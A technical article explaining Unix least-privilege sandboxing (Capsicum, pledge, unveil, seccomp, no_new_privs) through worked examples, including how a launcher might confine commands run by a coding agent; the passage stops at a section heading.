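# Retrofitting least privilege onto Unix processes with Capsicum, pledge, unveil, seccomp and Landlock

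## Ambient authority in Unix and what it takes to give it up

Unix and similar systems give a running program nearly all the permissions of the person who started it. Since the mid-2000s, their developers have added mechanisms that let a program permanently give up some of those permissions: seccomp and Landlock on Linux, Capsicum on FreeBSD, pledge and unveil on OpenBSD, and Seatbelt on macOS. Programmers call the result a sandbox. Web browsers and network tools, which handle untrusted data, were early users. Since 2025, command-line coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex CLI, which let a language model run commands on a developer's own machine, have also used seccomp, Landlock and Seatbelt.

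Suppose a developer, Ana, keeps a project in `/home/ana/shop` and uses `make test` to compile the code and run the tests. The command has to read system files such as compilers, shared libraries and settings under `/etc`, and it has to write output only inside the project directory. It does not need network access. A default Unix installation does not limit the command to this access, so `make test` can also read Ana's SSH keys (the secret files that log her in to other machines), overwrite documents elsewhere in her home directory and connect to any server on the internet.

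### How a program comes by its user's permissions

A process is a running program together with its memory and a record that the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps about it. The record includes a process number and several user IDs, which are integers that identify accounts. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, the real user ID determines who owns the process, and on most Unix systems the effective user ID determines which files it may open. Linux uses a separate ID for file checks, but it normally has the same value as the effective user ID.

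A process cannot access the disk or the network card directly. It makes a system call, which is a request that the kernel grants or refuses. *On the Security of UNIX* describes how the kernel decides whether a process may open a file. The kernel compares the process's effective user ID with the ID of the file's owner. If the two match, the owner's read, write and execute bits apply. Otherwise the kernel checks the file's group, and if that does not match either, it applies the bits for everybody else.

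When the kernel grants the request, it returns a file descriptor, a small integer that the process uses in later calls to read or write. Network connections have descriptors too. As capsicum-linux's *An Overview of Capsicum* (2015) points out, a process cannot make up a valid descriptor, because the object behind the number exists only inside the kernel. But it can pass a descriptor to another process.

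Starting a program usually takes two system calls. The first, fork, copies the calling process, including its user IDs. The second, exec, replaces the program running in the child with another one. The child keeps its process ID, and its open descriptors stay open by default, as Ubuntu's *execve* manual page specifies. When Ana types `make test`, her shell forks and the child becomes `make`, which forks in turn to start the compiler and each test program. All of these processes carry Ana's user ID and pass every file check that Ana would pass. The kernel does not check the user ID at all when a process makes an ordinary outgoing connection.

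Small tools also have more authority than they need. The program `ping`, which checks whether another machine answers, needs only to print text and exchange one kind of network packet. *Privilege drop, privilege separation, and restricted-service operating mode in OpenBSD* notes that `ping`, when run under a developer's account, can read SSH private keys, connect to any host, execute any program and access the graphics processor. A bug in the code that reads replies could give all of these abilities to whoever controls the other machine.

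### Ambient authority and least privilege

Ambient authority is permission that a process has simply because of the user it runs as, and that it can use without naming its source. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Its example is the Unix call that opens a file, for which the caller supplies a path but no credential. *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* (Anderson, 2017) also includes other processes, network sockets and shared memory, which a program reaches by number, address and name respectively.

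A clean-up script that deletes whatever directory a settings file lists will delete Ana's photographs if somebody changes the file to list her photo directory. This happens because the script never has to specify that it is using permission over the project rather than permission over her whole home directory. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone has manipulated it into misusing authority that it legitimately holds.

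Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists it among eight design principles, mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when a privilege is misused. Another of the eight is to start from no access and list what is allowed. A mistake in such a list usually blocks something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should be denied, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

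Miller and colleagues add that least privilege means limiting both the resources a permission covers and who holds it. Unix falls short on the second. Its permission checks treat all of Ana's processes as Ana, so they can't give her editor a permission without also giving it to her test command.

### Why the older controls did not help

File permissions protect the users of a shared machine from one another. The 2010 paper *Capsicum*, by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, introduced the FreeBSD mechanism and argued that file permissions do little for a single application that processes many kinds of data for one user. A system can use permissions to isolate a program by giving it its own account, as Android does for its apps. But moving a process from one account to another requires the privileges of root, the administrator's account, which Unix exempts from most checks.

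Confining a program with user IDs worked for the OpenSSH server, which accepts remote logins. Its developers split it into a monitor that kept root's powers and child processes that ran as the powerless user `nobody` or, after login, as the person who had logged in. Anderson gives two reasons for the success. The aim was to keep attackers from gaining root's powers, which user IDs can do, and the server already ran as root, so it could switch to a less privileged user. Neither reason applies to `make test`. The person at risk is the user it runs as, and starting it as root just so that it could switch users would introduce a new danger.

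The system call chroot, which changes the directory that a process sees as `/`, is also restricted to privileged processes. According to the Linux man-pages' *chroot(2)*, it is not intended for security. A process can still reach outside the new root through descriptors opened before the call, and if someone moves its working directory out of the tree, it can climb from there to the rest of the disk. Google's Chromium browser nevertheless used chroot for one of its Linux sandboxes. Watson and colleagues found that Chromium had to include a helper program running as root to make the call, and that the confined process could still use the network.

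Mandatory access control, which SELinux and AppArmor provide on Linux, enforces a system-wide policy that overrides users' own choices. An administrator can use it to confine a program without changing the program's code. But changing an SELinux policy takes system privilege, so a program cannot adjust its own limits to each task. The policy also repeats, in a second language, what the program's code already implies. Anderson says even some modern AppArmor profiles run to hundreds of lines, and capsicum-linux observes that such policies drift as the program changes, usually towards leniency. Ana administers her own laptop and could write a policy for `make test`, but she would have to revise it for every new project directory.

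### Four properties of a usable mechanism

What an ordinary program can do with a mechanism depends on the answers to four questions.

- Can an unprivileged process use it? If the answer is no, the program needs root or a helper that has root, and the helper becomes a target.
- Can the process undo it? An attacker who takes over a process can make any system call that the process could make, including one that lifts the restriction.
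- Do children and exec'd programs inherit it? If they do not, a restricted process can regain what it lost by starting another program.
- Which objects can it name? A rule can refer only to what the mechanism recognises: system calls, file paths, network ports or open descriptors. A rule that sees only the number of a system call can forbid all new connections, but it cannot allow writing in `/home/ana/shop` and refuse it in `/home/ana/photos`.

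The chroot call does poorly on these tests. It requires privilege, a process that keeps root's powers can escape with a few system calls, and it changes only how the kernel looks up paths. It does meet the inheritance test, since the changed root survives both fork and exec.

### Set-user-ID programs and no_new_privs

Inheritance across exec conflicts with an old Unix feature, the set-user-ID bit. When a process execs a program file with this bit set, it takes the file owner's user ID as its effective user ID. This is how an ordinary user can run `sudo`, or on some systems `ping`, with root's powers.

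Suppose one of Ana's processes filters its own system calls and then starts a set-user-ID `ping`. Running as root, `ping` opens the special socket it needs and then makes a system call to switch back to Ana's user ID. If the filter made the kernel skip that call and report success, `ping` would keep reading packets from strangers as root, and an unprivileged process would have used a restriction to corrupt a privileged one. Unprivileged chroot is banned for the same reason. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, a caller could otherwise put a forged `/etc/passwd`, the list of accounts, in front of a program that relies on it.

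The no_new_privs flag, available in Linux since version 3.5, closes this route. A process sets it with one system call, and from then on exec grants no privilege that the process did not already have. In the example, `ping` still starts, but it runs as Ana and fails if it needs root to open its socket. Child processes and later programs inherit the flag, and no process can clear it. Linux can therefore let unprivileged processes install seccomp filters, provided the flag is set. Capsicum instead prevents set-user-ID programs from raising privilege inside its restricted mode.

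The flag alone takes away none of the access a process already has, so a process that sets it can still read Ana's keys and use the network. The process can also still gain access without calling exec. If it is suitably privileged, it can change its user ID, and another program can pass it an open descriptor through a Unix-domain socket, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. When a process with the flag set starts another program, a mandatory policy may fail to tighten at exec, so the flag can interfere with confinement that the system would otherwise have applied.

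### Self-confinement and confinement by a launcher

In self-confinement, a program's developers change it to give up authority it will not need. They know where start-up ends, so they can choose when the program does this. For example, `ping` can open its socket and read its options, then drop the authority it no longer needs before the first packet arrives. The limits can also depend on those options. OpenBSD's `ping` keeps the ability to look up host names only if the user has not asked for numeric addresses.

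A launcher can confine programs that were not written to confine themselves. The launcher forks, and the child restricts itself and then execs the target program, which runs within those limits from the start. Watson and colleagues discuss an early design of this kind, Seaborn's PLASH, a command shell that keeps the user's full authority and runs each program of a pipeline in a sandbox. The programs need almost no modification, but Watson and colleagues note that the approach becomes awkward outside a pipeline. There, the compression tool `gzip` itself performs operations that need the user's authority, and the shell would have to take over that logic.

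A launcher's generality comes with looser limits. The restrictions apply before the target executes its first instruction, so they must allow whatever start-up requires. On Linux, for instance, most programs begin with a dynamic linker that opens shared libraries, which is one reason `make test` has to read system files. The OpenBSD developer's essay describes the same problem with systrace, an earlier tool that took its policy from outside the program: a confined program kept its start-up permissions for as long as it ran. A launcher also has to close stray descriptors before exec, because a rule that the kernel applies when a process opens a path does not affect files that are already open.

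A coding agent has to launch programs its developers didn't write, such as `make`, the compiler and the project's tests. The model chooses each command at run time, perhaps `make test` now and a text search or a package installer a minute later, so the developers cannot know in advance what the command will need. Unless restricted, these programs inherit the same authority the agent inherited. *Zero Ambient Authority*, a post from the company grith, describes the agent as able to read every file its user can read and reach every network endpoint the machine can reach. grith sells a security proxy for coding agents, but its description follows directly from how fork and exec treat user IDs.

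The agent cannot restrict itself at the start, either, because the restriction is irreversible and an agent whose model runs on a remote server needs the network to reach it. So the agent forks first, and only the child gives up the network and the right to write outside `/home/ana/shop` before it executes `make`. The compiler and each test inherit these limits. If the tests load a library that contains hostile code, the code still runs, but it cannot open a connection or alter Ana's shell start-up file. Whether it can read her SSH keys depends on how precisely the launcher can separate system files from everything else that Ana's user ID can open.

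## How Capsicum turns file descriptors into the only authority

Capsicum separates system files from Ana's SSH keys by preventing a process from requesting either by name. A process in Capsicum's restricted mode can use the descriptors it already holds and derive further ones from them, but it cannot open a file by its full path, signal another process by number or connect to a network address. Running as Ana is therefore no longer enough to open one of Ana's files. The kernel still applies ordinary file permissions, and capsicum-linux notes that holding a descriptor does not override them.

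### What cap_enter takes away

A process enters capability mode with the system call `cap_enter`, which takes no arguments and needs no privilege. The kernel sets a flag in its record of the process, and no later call clears it. According to FreeBSD's *CAP_ENTER(2)* manual page, a second `cap_enter` does nothing, and every child the process forks afterwards starts in capability mode.

The flag cuts the process off from global namespaces, which are sets of names or numbers that any process on the machine can use to refer to an object. Watson and colleagues list eleven in FreeBSD. File paths, process IDs and network addresses matter most to ordinary programs. The list also includes the names of shared memory and message queues, the handles that the NFS network file system uses to identify files, the system clocks, and the table of kernel settings and statistics that programs read with `sysctl`.

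Some system calls still work in a restricted form. A program may use `sysctl` to learn about its own memory layout, but it could also watch the machine's network connections that way. The developers therefore marked individual entries as safe, about 30 of 3,000 in 2010 and about 60 of more than 15,000 in FreeBSD 15.1, according to FreeBSD's *CAPSICUM(4)*. A process can still create shared memory, but only if it is unnamed. It can also read and write through open descriptors and accept connections on a socket that is already listening. Capsicum does not limit processor time or memory, because neither has a descriptor, so hostile code can still use up both.

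Capsicum makes most of its checks deep in the kernel, in the code that carries out each operation, rather than at system call entry. All path lookups go through one function, `namei`, so one check there covers every call that leads to a lookup. Even `fexecve`, which executes a program from a descriptor instead of a path, can lead to one, because the program file usually contains the path of the dynamic linker and the kernel opens that path itself. A filter that checked only the arguments of `fexecve` would miss this lookup.

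### Opening files beneath a directory

Few programs can open every file they will need before entering capability mode, so the mode still allows `openat`, which takes a directory descriptor and a path relative to that directory. In an example from the 2010 paper, descriptor 4 refers to `/lib`. The call `openat(4, "libc.so.7")` succeeds, while `openat(4, "/etc/passwd")` and `openat(4, "../etc/passwd")` both fail.

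FreeBSD's *OPEN(2)* gives the current rules for capability mode. Plain `open` fails for every path. The process cannot follow a symbolic link inside an open directory if the link points to an absolute path or leads outside that directory. Nor can it start from its current working directory, which does not count as an open directory. The kernel reports these refusals with two dedicated error codes, ECAPMODE and ENOTCAPABLE, so a developer can tell a sandbox refusal from a missing file.

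The first version of Capsicum rejected every path containing `..`, even harmless ones such as `src/../Makefile`. Watson and colleagues feared a race in which two cooperating sandboxes rearranged the directory tree during a lookup, so that the kernel's check against leaving the starting directory would always pass. FreeBSD later allowed `..` as long as the lookup never leaves that directory, according to the developer emaste's *MFC Capsicum open(2) and openat(2) documentation*. Administrators can restore the ban.

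### Rights that can only shrink

The mode in which a file is opened limits only some of the operations on its descriptor. A process that has opened a file read-only can still change the file's permissions by calling `fchmod` on the descriptor. Capsicum therefore gives each descriptor a set of rights, chosen from about 60 in the original design. CAP_READ permits reading, CAP_FCHMOD permits changing permissions, and CAP_LOOKUP lets a directory serve as the starting point for `openat`. Capsicum calls a descriptor with such a set of rights a capability. This is unrelated to Linux capabilities, which divide root's power into separate privileges.

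A descriptor that comes from `open` or `socket` starts with every right. The process narrows these rights with `cap_rights_limit`, naming the ones to keep. The new set must be a subset of the old one, so no sequence of calls can restore a right. Two further calls limit `ioctl` and `fcntl`, each of which covers many different operations. In the 2010 design, a call named `cap_new` instead wrapped a descriptor in a second object. A later overhaul, described in the change log for FreeBSD's *cap_enter.2*, gave every descriptor its own rights and retired `cap_new`.

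A file opened through `openat` inherits the rights of the directory, and a connection accepted from a listening socket inherits the socket's. This keeps the rules simple, but the drawback, according to capsicum-linux, is that the directory must hold every right that any file under it will need.

A process can also combine its rights on two directories to get around a limit on one of them. FreeBSD's *RIGHTS(4)* warns that a process allowed to move files out of a directory it cannot read may move them into one it can. Suppose a launcher gave Ana's test command full rights over the project and a descriptor without CAP_READ for a folder of passwords. To keep the passwords unreadable, the launcher would also have to withhold the rights to move and link files out of that folder.

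### Process descriptors, message passing and Casper

Without process IDs, a sandboxed program needs another way to manage its children. The call `pdfork` creates a child and returns a process descriptor, which the parent can use to send signals or wait for the child to exit. If the parent closes the descriptor, the child dies, unless the parent set an option to prevent this when creating it. Debian's *PDFORK(2)*, an older copy of the FreeBSD manual page, adds that the parent does not receive the usual `SIGCHLD` signal when such a child exits. A library can therefore run a sandboxed worker without causing an unexpected signal in the program that loaded it.

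A process in capability mode can gain authority over a new object if another process gives it a descriptor. Processes can send descriptors in messages over a Unix-domain socket, and the receiver gets its own number for the same open object. Rights belong to the descriptor, not the open file, so the sender can pass on a read-only descriptor while keeping one that also allows writing. Watson and colleagues suggest using descriptor passing for file dialogues. The dialogue would run with the user's full authority, and when the user picked a document, the sandboxed application would receive a descriptor for that document alone.

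Casper is a set of helper services for library functions that depend on global names. For instance, the C library looks up a host name by reading `/etc/resolv.conf` and contacting a name server, both of which capability mode forbids. The example program in FreeBSD's *cap_dns.3* connects to Casper before entering capability mode. It then opens the name-lookup service through that connection and can restrict the service to one kind of lookup, such as finding the name for an address. Other Casper services in FreeBSD open files named on the command line, read the group database and provide network functions.

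An inherited channel to Casper's network service can give a process network access even in capability mode. In the *cap net.3* example from CheriBSD, a FreeBSD derivative, a program in capability mode resolves a host name through Casper and connects to that host. To keep `make test` off the network, a launcher therefore has to close any Casper channel as well as any open network socket.

### Retrofitting tcpdump

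`tcpdump` captures packets from a network interface and prints them as text. Its parsing code handles untrusted data and had a long history of vulnerabilities, which made `tcpdump` a natural first candidate for Watson and colleagues to sandbox with Capsicum.

At start-up, `tcpdump` compiles the user's filter expression, opens the packet-capture device `/dev/bpf` and attaches the filter to it. Opening the device needs ambient authority. The program then reads and prints packets in a loop, using only descriptors it already has. The researchers put `cap_enter` immediately before this loop, which took two lines including the error check.

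They then listed the program's remaining descriptors with `procstat`. Standard input still gave full access to Ana's terminal, so an attacker who took over the parser could have read her key presses. Six more lines of code fixed this by limiting standard input to the right to report its own status, and the two output streams to the rights to report status, seek and write.

Sandboxing `tcpdump` broke its host name lookups. By default it prints host names next to addresses, but the C library does not read its name-server settings until the first lookup, which now came after `cap_enter`. A system call trace showed the library failing to open `/etc/resolv.conf` and then failing to connect to a name server. The researchers fixed this by switching to a lightweight resolver, which passes each query to a local daemon outside the sandbox.

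Libraries often delay their set-up in this way, and the main program's author may not know. The 2024 FreeBSD bug report *dlopen() is unusable for capsicum* concerns `dlopen`, which loads a library while a program is running. The reporter settled on `fdlopen`, which takes a descriptor. A FreeBSD setting also sends a process a debugging signal whenever Capsicum refuses one of its calls, which helps developers find such cases before users do.

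The compression tool `gzip` was harder to adapt because it opens files as it works through its arguments. Watson and colleagues split it into one process that opens the files and a sandboxed process that receives pairs of descriptors and does the compressing. The split added 409 lines, about 16% of the source code. At first the new version was unexpectedly faster than the old one, because the compression level, held in a global variable, had not been passed to the sandbox, which therefore used the wrong algorithm. The compiler gave no warning because the variable was correctly defined in both processes.

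### Chromium's sandboxes and the cost in time

By 2010 Chromium had a different sandbox for nearly every system it ran on, and Watson and colleagues added one for FreeBSD. The table combines the line counts in their paper with the ratings in their conference slides. The columns after the line count give their judgement of whether the sandbox isolates each resource, except for the last column, which records whether a program can create the sandbox without system privilege.

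| Sandbox | Lines of code | Files | Communication between processes | Network | One sandbox from another | No privilege needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows access control lists | 22,350 | partly | partly | no | no | yes |
| Linux chroot | 605 | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| macOS Seatbelt | 560 | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Linux SELinux | 200 | yes | partly | yes | no | no |
| Linux seccomp | 11,301 | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
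| FreeBSD Capsicum | 100 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Most of the Windows code forwards forbidden system calls to a trusted process. Even so, the Windows sandbox did not protect USB sticks that used the older FAT format, and a confined process could contact any server on the internet. The seccomp row refers to seccomp's original form, which allowed little beyond reading, writing and exiting. Chromium used more than a thousand lines of hand-written assembly code to forward everything else to a trusted thread, which would open any file for reading.

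Capsicum's inventors drew up the ratings, and the figure of 100 lines somewhat understates the work involved. Chromium's developers had already divided the browser into processes designed not to open files for themselves, and according to the paper, the short patch would have been impossible without this work. The comparison also dates from 2010. Anderson noted in 2017 that Chrome had since dropped the chroot sandbox on Linux.

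"Capsicum: Practical Capabilities for UNIX" reports benchmarks from an eight-core 1.86 GHz Xeon machine. Entering capability mode took 1.22 microseconds, about as long as chroot and slightly less than changing the user ID. Most traditional sandboxes do both of those things, so the paper estimates that entering a Capsicum sandbox is roughly twice as fast. Checking rights added about 0.06 microseconds to each operation on a descriptor, which slowed a bare status request by 10.2% and a read of 10,000 bytes by 4.4%. The paper reports no detectable slowdown in `tcpdump`.

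Running a sandbox in a separate process adds much more overhead. Creating one, exchanging a message with it and destroying it took about 1.5 milliseconds. The sandboxed `gzip` took an extra 2.37 milliseconds per run, regardless of file size. For files of around 512 kilobytes, its run time was within 5% of the unsandboxed version's.

### Why `make test` fails in capability mode

In principle, Capsicum can express the policy for Ana's test command almost exactly. A launcher opens `/home/ana/shop` with rights to look up, read, write and create files. It opens `/usr`, `/lib` and `/etc` with rights to look up and read, and to execute where programs need it. It closes all other descriptors except the output streams, then calls `cap_enter` to enter capability mode. The command can't reach Ana's SSH keys or photographs because no descriptor leads to them. New internet connections also fail, because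 the `CAP_CONNECT` right has an effect only outside capability mode.

These restrictions, including capability mode, persist when a process executes a new program. As on Linux, descriptors stay open by default, and FreeBSD's *EXECVE(2)* specifies that exec does not alter them. The launcher can therefore choose exactly which directories the new program receives.

The first difficulty is starting `make`. The launcher cannot exec it by path, and `fexecve` fails because the kernel still tries to open the dynamic linker by the path stored in the program file. On FreeBSD, the launcher can instead run the dynamic linker directly, pass it the program's descriptor, and list descriptors for the library directories in the variable LD_LIBRARY_PATH_FDS, which FreeBSD's *RTLD(1)* describes. Anderson (2017), in *svn commit*, added the option to name the program by descriptor so that dynamically linked programs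 could start from within capability mode.

When `make` starts, it tries to open `Makefile`. The process already holds a descriptor for the directory containing the file, with all the necessary rights. But an unmodified `make` calls `open` with a path, and the kernel returns ECAPMODE. To succeed, the program would have to identify the descriptor for the project directory, say 5, and call `openat(5, "Makefile")`.

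Modifying `make` alone would not be enough, because it starts the compiler by path, and the compiler opens `/usr/include/stdio.h` by absolute path. The project's own tests may open temporary files or time-zone data the same way. When a process runs a script through `fexecve`, the kernel also gives the interpreter an absolute path to open, of the form `/dev/fd/5`. A coding agent would need modified versions of every compiler, interpreter and test library it might run, or a layer underneath them that turned each path into a lookup beneath the right descriptor. Anderson mentioned continuing work on sandboxing programs that are unaware of Capsicum, which would be the kind of support a launcher needs.

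### Capsicum against seccomp and pledge

Anderson's 2017 article compares Capsicum with seccomp, which filters system calls on Linux, and pledge, which lets an OpenBSD program declare the groups of calls it will use. Anderson helped create Capsicum, and the article favours it, but readers can check his main argument without trusting his judgement because it concerns what each mechanism examines.

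Both seccomp and pledge decide by system call, and Anderson argues that this makes inconsistent policies easy to write. His sample seccomp filter blocks `open` but allows `openat`, which can open the same files. A pledge that lets a program open its private files for writing also lets it open any other file that its user may write. A filter also cannot safely check a path before the kernel looks it up, because another process may change a symbolic link in between. Capsicum avoids this race by applying its restriction during the lookup. Anderson also objected that pledge's restrictions, as of 2017, lapsed at exec.

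The point about paths matters most for Ana's launcher, because neither seccomp nor pledge alone can allow writing in `/home/ana/shop` and forbid it in `/home/ana/photos`. But the article predates OpenBSD's unveil and Linux's Landlock, so it does not settle how Capsicum compares with the mechanisms available now. Both restrict access by location in the file system and let programs keep using ordinary paths.

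Anderson finds pledge considerably simpler to use than seccomp, and writes that Capsicum takes very little effort to apply in some programs. One reply is that developers must restructure their other programs to use Capsicum, so its cleaner model will protect fewer of them. Capsicum's creators accept much of this premise. *A Taste of Capsicum*, the shorter version of their paper, names programmability as the largest problem with Capsicum and similar approaches, because the developer of a program on one machine ends up writing a distributed system. According to capsicum-linux, though, adding Capsicum to an existing program is generally easier than writing a seccomp filter for it, because the developer works out which objects the program uses and does not have to list every system call that it and its libraries make.

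The reply is weak for `tcpdump`, where about ten lines of changes were enough, and stronger for `gzip`. It is close to decisive for a launcher that must run whatever commands a language model chooses, since nobody can restructure those commands in advance.

### FreeBSD and Linux since the paper

Capsicum first appeared in FreeBSD 9.0. The base system program bhyve, which runs virtual machines, later adopted it. Anderson presents bhyve as needing few changes. The program opens the message files it will need, limits its output streams and enters capability mode. Like `tcpdump`, bhyve can gather its resources before doing the risky work.

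The FreeBSD 15 series, released from 2025 onwards, has kept this design and extended the calls around it. Version 15.0 added an option to `open` that closes a descriptor in any forked child, which is useful when every inherited descriptor grants authority. FreeBSD's current *PDFORK(2)* lists `pdwait`, which waits for a child through its process descriptor and is missing from Debian's older copy. In May 2026, a manual change by Evans (2026), *fexecve(2): call out a scenario where you want !O_EXEC*, warned developers that they may need to avoid the execute-only open mode when running a script.

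Google was already working on a Linux port of Capsicum in 2010. By 2015, according to capsicum-linux, the port implemented capability mode mostly as a seccomp filter, which left around half of Linux's system calls available. The port never became part of the main Linux kernel.

Linux later adopted the idea of confining a path lookup to a directory. The call `openat2`, added in Linux 5.6 in 2020, accepts the flag RESOLVE_BENEATH, which makes the lookup fail if it would leave the starting directory. FreeBSD offers a similar flag to programs outside capability mode. An archive extractor can use either flag to stop a hostile archive from writing outside the target folder. But the program chooses whether to set the flag on each call, so the flag does not confine `make test`. Hostile code in one of the tests can omit it, or call `open` and read Ana's keys.

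## How pledge and unveil limit a program to what it declares

OpenBSD's pledge and unveil let a program keep opening files by path, which Capsicum's capability mode forbids. The program calls pledge to declare which kinds of operation it will still need, and unveil to list the files and directories it will still use. Neither call requires root, and the kernel enforces the declarations from then on.

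The `pledge` and `unveil` calls grew out of OpenBSD's failure with systrace, Niels Provos's tool for checking each system call and its arguments against a policy. OpenBSD included systrace for years, but according to *Privilege drop, privilege separation, and restricted-service operating mode in OpenBSD*, the OpenSSH server was its only user in the base system, the set of programs that OpenBSD's developers maintain and ship together. In 2015 the project's leader, Theo de Raadt, persuaded Nicholas Marriott to use systrace on `file`, which guesses a file's type from its contents. The result was so painful to maintain that it lasted half a year.

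Much of the labour of writing a systrace policy came from having to specify system calls. Programmers call functions in the C library and often do not know which system calls those functions make. For broad calls such as `ioctl` and `sysctl`, a policy also had to list the permitted arguments.

According to *Pledge*, part of isopenbsdsecu.re's independent review of OpenBSD's defences, De Raadt proposed a replacement called `tame` in July 2015 and renamed it pledge a month later. To design it, the developers studied every program in the base system and sorted what each one needed into broad categories.

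### Promises

These categories became promises, which are named groups of system calls with rules about how the calls behave. A program passes the kernel a string of names, such as `"stdio rpath"`, and loses access to nearly everything else. OpenBSD's *pledge(2)* manual page lists about three dozen groups, and most programs need only a few of them.

| Promise | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `stdio` | reading and writing open descriptors, managing memory, reading the clock, waiting for child processes |
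| `rpath` | looking up paths, reading file details, opening files for reading |
| `wpath` | opening files for writing |
| `cpath` | creating and removing files |
| `inet` | creating internet sockets, connecting and listening |
| `proc` | forking, sending signals, changing priorities |
| `exec` | executing another program |

Some promises allow a call only with certain arguments. `stdio` includes `sendto`, but only without a destination address, so a process can send data over a connection it already has but cannot address a packet to a new machine. The `dns` promise permits a special type of socket that the C library uses only for name lookups on port 53. Among other effects, the first pledge call stops the process from setting the set-user-ID bit on a file, whatever it promised, and from making memory executable unless it promised `prot_exec`.

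If a process tries something outside its promises, the kernel usually kills it with an uncatchable SIGABRT signal and, if possible, saves a copy of its memory for debugging. An attacker who has taken over the process therefore cannot try one forbidden call after another. If the program's promises include `error`, the forbidden call instead fails with the error code ENOSYS and the program keeps running.

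Later calls to pledge can only remove promises. A program often starts with a broad list of promises and shortens it as it finishes each stage of its work. An empty string leaves only the system call for exiting, which is enough for a process that does calculations in memory it shares with another process.

The pledged version of `file` works in stages. It begins with seven promises and forks. The parent keeps `stdio rpath sendfd`, so it can open files for reading and send their descriptors to the child, but it never examines the contents. The child does the risky parsing and ends with `stdio recvfd`, so it cannot open files itself. The parent can still read SSH keys, but neither process can connect to the internet or open a file for writing.

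OpenBSD's developers keep the list of promises short. They generally add a new one only when at least two programs need it. Before adding a system call to an existing promise, they consider what every program already using that promise would then be able to do.

### Hiding the rest of the file system

The promise `rpath` covers every file that the user may read. Bob Beck's 2018 conference slides, *Pledge, and Unveil, in OpenBSD*, give the example of Chrome, whose processes had pledged, though some could still read the user's SSH keys. Beck and de Raadt designed unveil to close this gap.

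The first unveil call hides the whole file system from the process except for the path it names, and each further call adds a path. The program gives each path permissions, written as letters: `r` for reading, `w` for writing, `x` for executing, and `c` for creating and removing. A directory's permissions apply to everything beneath it, unless the program has unveiled a more specific path. A program could therefore unveil `/home/ana/shop` for writing and `/home/ana/shop/.git` for reading only.

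When a program violates its unveil restrictions, the kernel returns an error and does not kill the process. According to OpenBSD's *unveil* manual page, the error for an unlisted path is ENOENT, the same as for a file that does not exist. If the path is listed but the operation needs a permission that the program left out, the error is EACCES.

The kernel tracks an unveiled directory itself rather than its name, so if a build deletes its output directory and creates a new one with the same name, the new one appears not to exist. The kernel tracks an unveiled file by its name within the containing directory, so a program can delete and recreate that file. The manual page warns that programs misbehave badly when their files unexpectedly disappear, and recommends unveiling whole directories in many cases.

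Until the program locks its list of unveiled paths, an attacker who takes over the process can add more. The program locks the list by calling `unveil(NULL, NULL)` or by calling `pledge` without the `unveil` promise.

The first method suits programs that cannot use pledge. OpenBSD's `dhcpleased`, which obtains network addresses, has a parent process that runs as root and may have to open a packet-capture device at any time. No pledge promise permits this, so the parent unveils its settings file, the device and the directory for its records, and then locks the list.

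### A program that confines itself

Suppose Ana's tests leave result files in `/home/ana/shop/results`, and she writes a small program to summarise them. Other people's code produced some of these files, so she treats them as untrusted. The core of her program could look like this:

```c
int
main(void)
{
	FILE *out;

	read_settings("/etc/summarise.conf");
	out = fopen("/home/ana/shop/summary.txt", "w");
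	if (out == NULL)
		err(1, "summary.txt");

	if (unveil("/home/ana/shop/results", "r") == -1)
		err(1, "unveil");
	if (pledge("stdio rpath", NULL) == -1)
		err(1, "pledge");

	summarise_results(out);		/* untrusted input */
	return 0;
}
```

The program first reads its settings and creates the output file, the steps that need the most authority. After the pledge it can no longer open any file for writing, but `stdio` still lets it write to `out`, which is already open. The unveil call has to come before the pledge because the pledge omits the `unveil` promise. Omitting it also locks the list of unveiled paths.

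If Ana moved `read_settings` below the unveil call, the program would report that its settings file did not exist. If she opened the output file after the pledge, the kernel would kill the program. Both mistakes would show up the first time she ran it. Calling `summarise_results` before the pledge is more dangerous, because the program would appear to work normally. An attacker who exploited a parser bug with a malicious result file would then have all of Ana's authority. With the calls in the correct order, the attacker could still falsify the summary and read the other results, but could not reach her keys, open a connection or start another program.

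As with Capsicum, a developer may first have to change an older program so that it opens files and sockets at the start. Many programs then need only one or two unveil calls, often right before the pledge. OpenBSD's *The Evolution of unveil* gives the example of `acme-client`, which fetches web certificates. One of its processes unveils the directory where the program stores the certificates, and another unveils the file that lists trusted certificate authorities.

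### System files and the changes of 2025 and 2026

If Ana's program prints the local time, the C library has to open `/etc/localtime`, which she did not unveil. The open succeeds because OpenBSD's kernel makes exceptions for a few system files, including time-zone data and, with the right promises, the settings for name lookups. SerenityOS developer awesomekling wrote in *pledge() and unveil() in SerenityOS* (January 2020) that the system was the second to adopt both calls. SerenityOS avoided these exceptions because it seemed strange for a kernel to assume where files are.

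The exceptions were a weak point. Until 2026, OpenBSD's kernel recognised the special paths no matter which code in the process opened them. Alfredo Ortega disclosed a bypass, described on isopenbsdsecu.re, in which an attacker with root privileges could place symbolic links in the time-zone directory and use them to reach other files from inside the sandbox. The need for root limited the danger. In March 2026, after a report from David Leadbeater, the developers also tightened the check that stopped paths from leaving that directory through `..`.

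OpenBSD 7.9, released in May 2026, replaced the old exception with `__pledge_open`, a hidden system call for the C library's internal use. A program cannot open the special files itself, and according to the OpenBSD (2026) release notes, it cannot pass the descriptors the library opens this way to another process. The release also fixed how unveil handles a file system mounted on top of another one's root.

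The developers also removed the promise `tmppath`, which had let programs create temporary files in `/tmp` without wider access to the disk. According to the log message for the change (OpenBSD, 2026), de Raadt and Beck had invented unveil because they could not extend `tmppath` to general use. Programs now unveil `/tmp` with the permissions `rwc` and promise `rpath wpath cpath`. A program that still asks for `tmppath` gets an error from pledge, so the developers converted the base system and 18 third-party packages before the removal.

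The main change in 2025 was to the tools used with pledge and unveil. OpenBSD 7.8, released that October, redesigned its profiler, which measures where a program spends its time. According to rsadowski's *openbsd 78*, the profiler now works with pledged and unveiled programs.

### What a new program inherits

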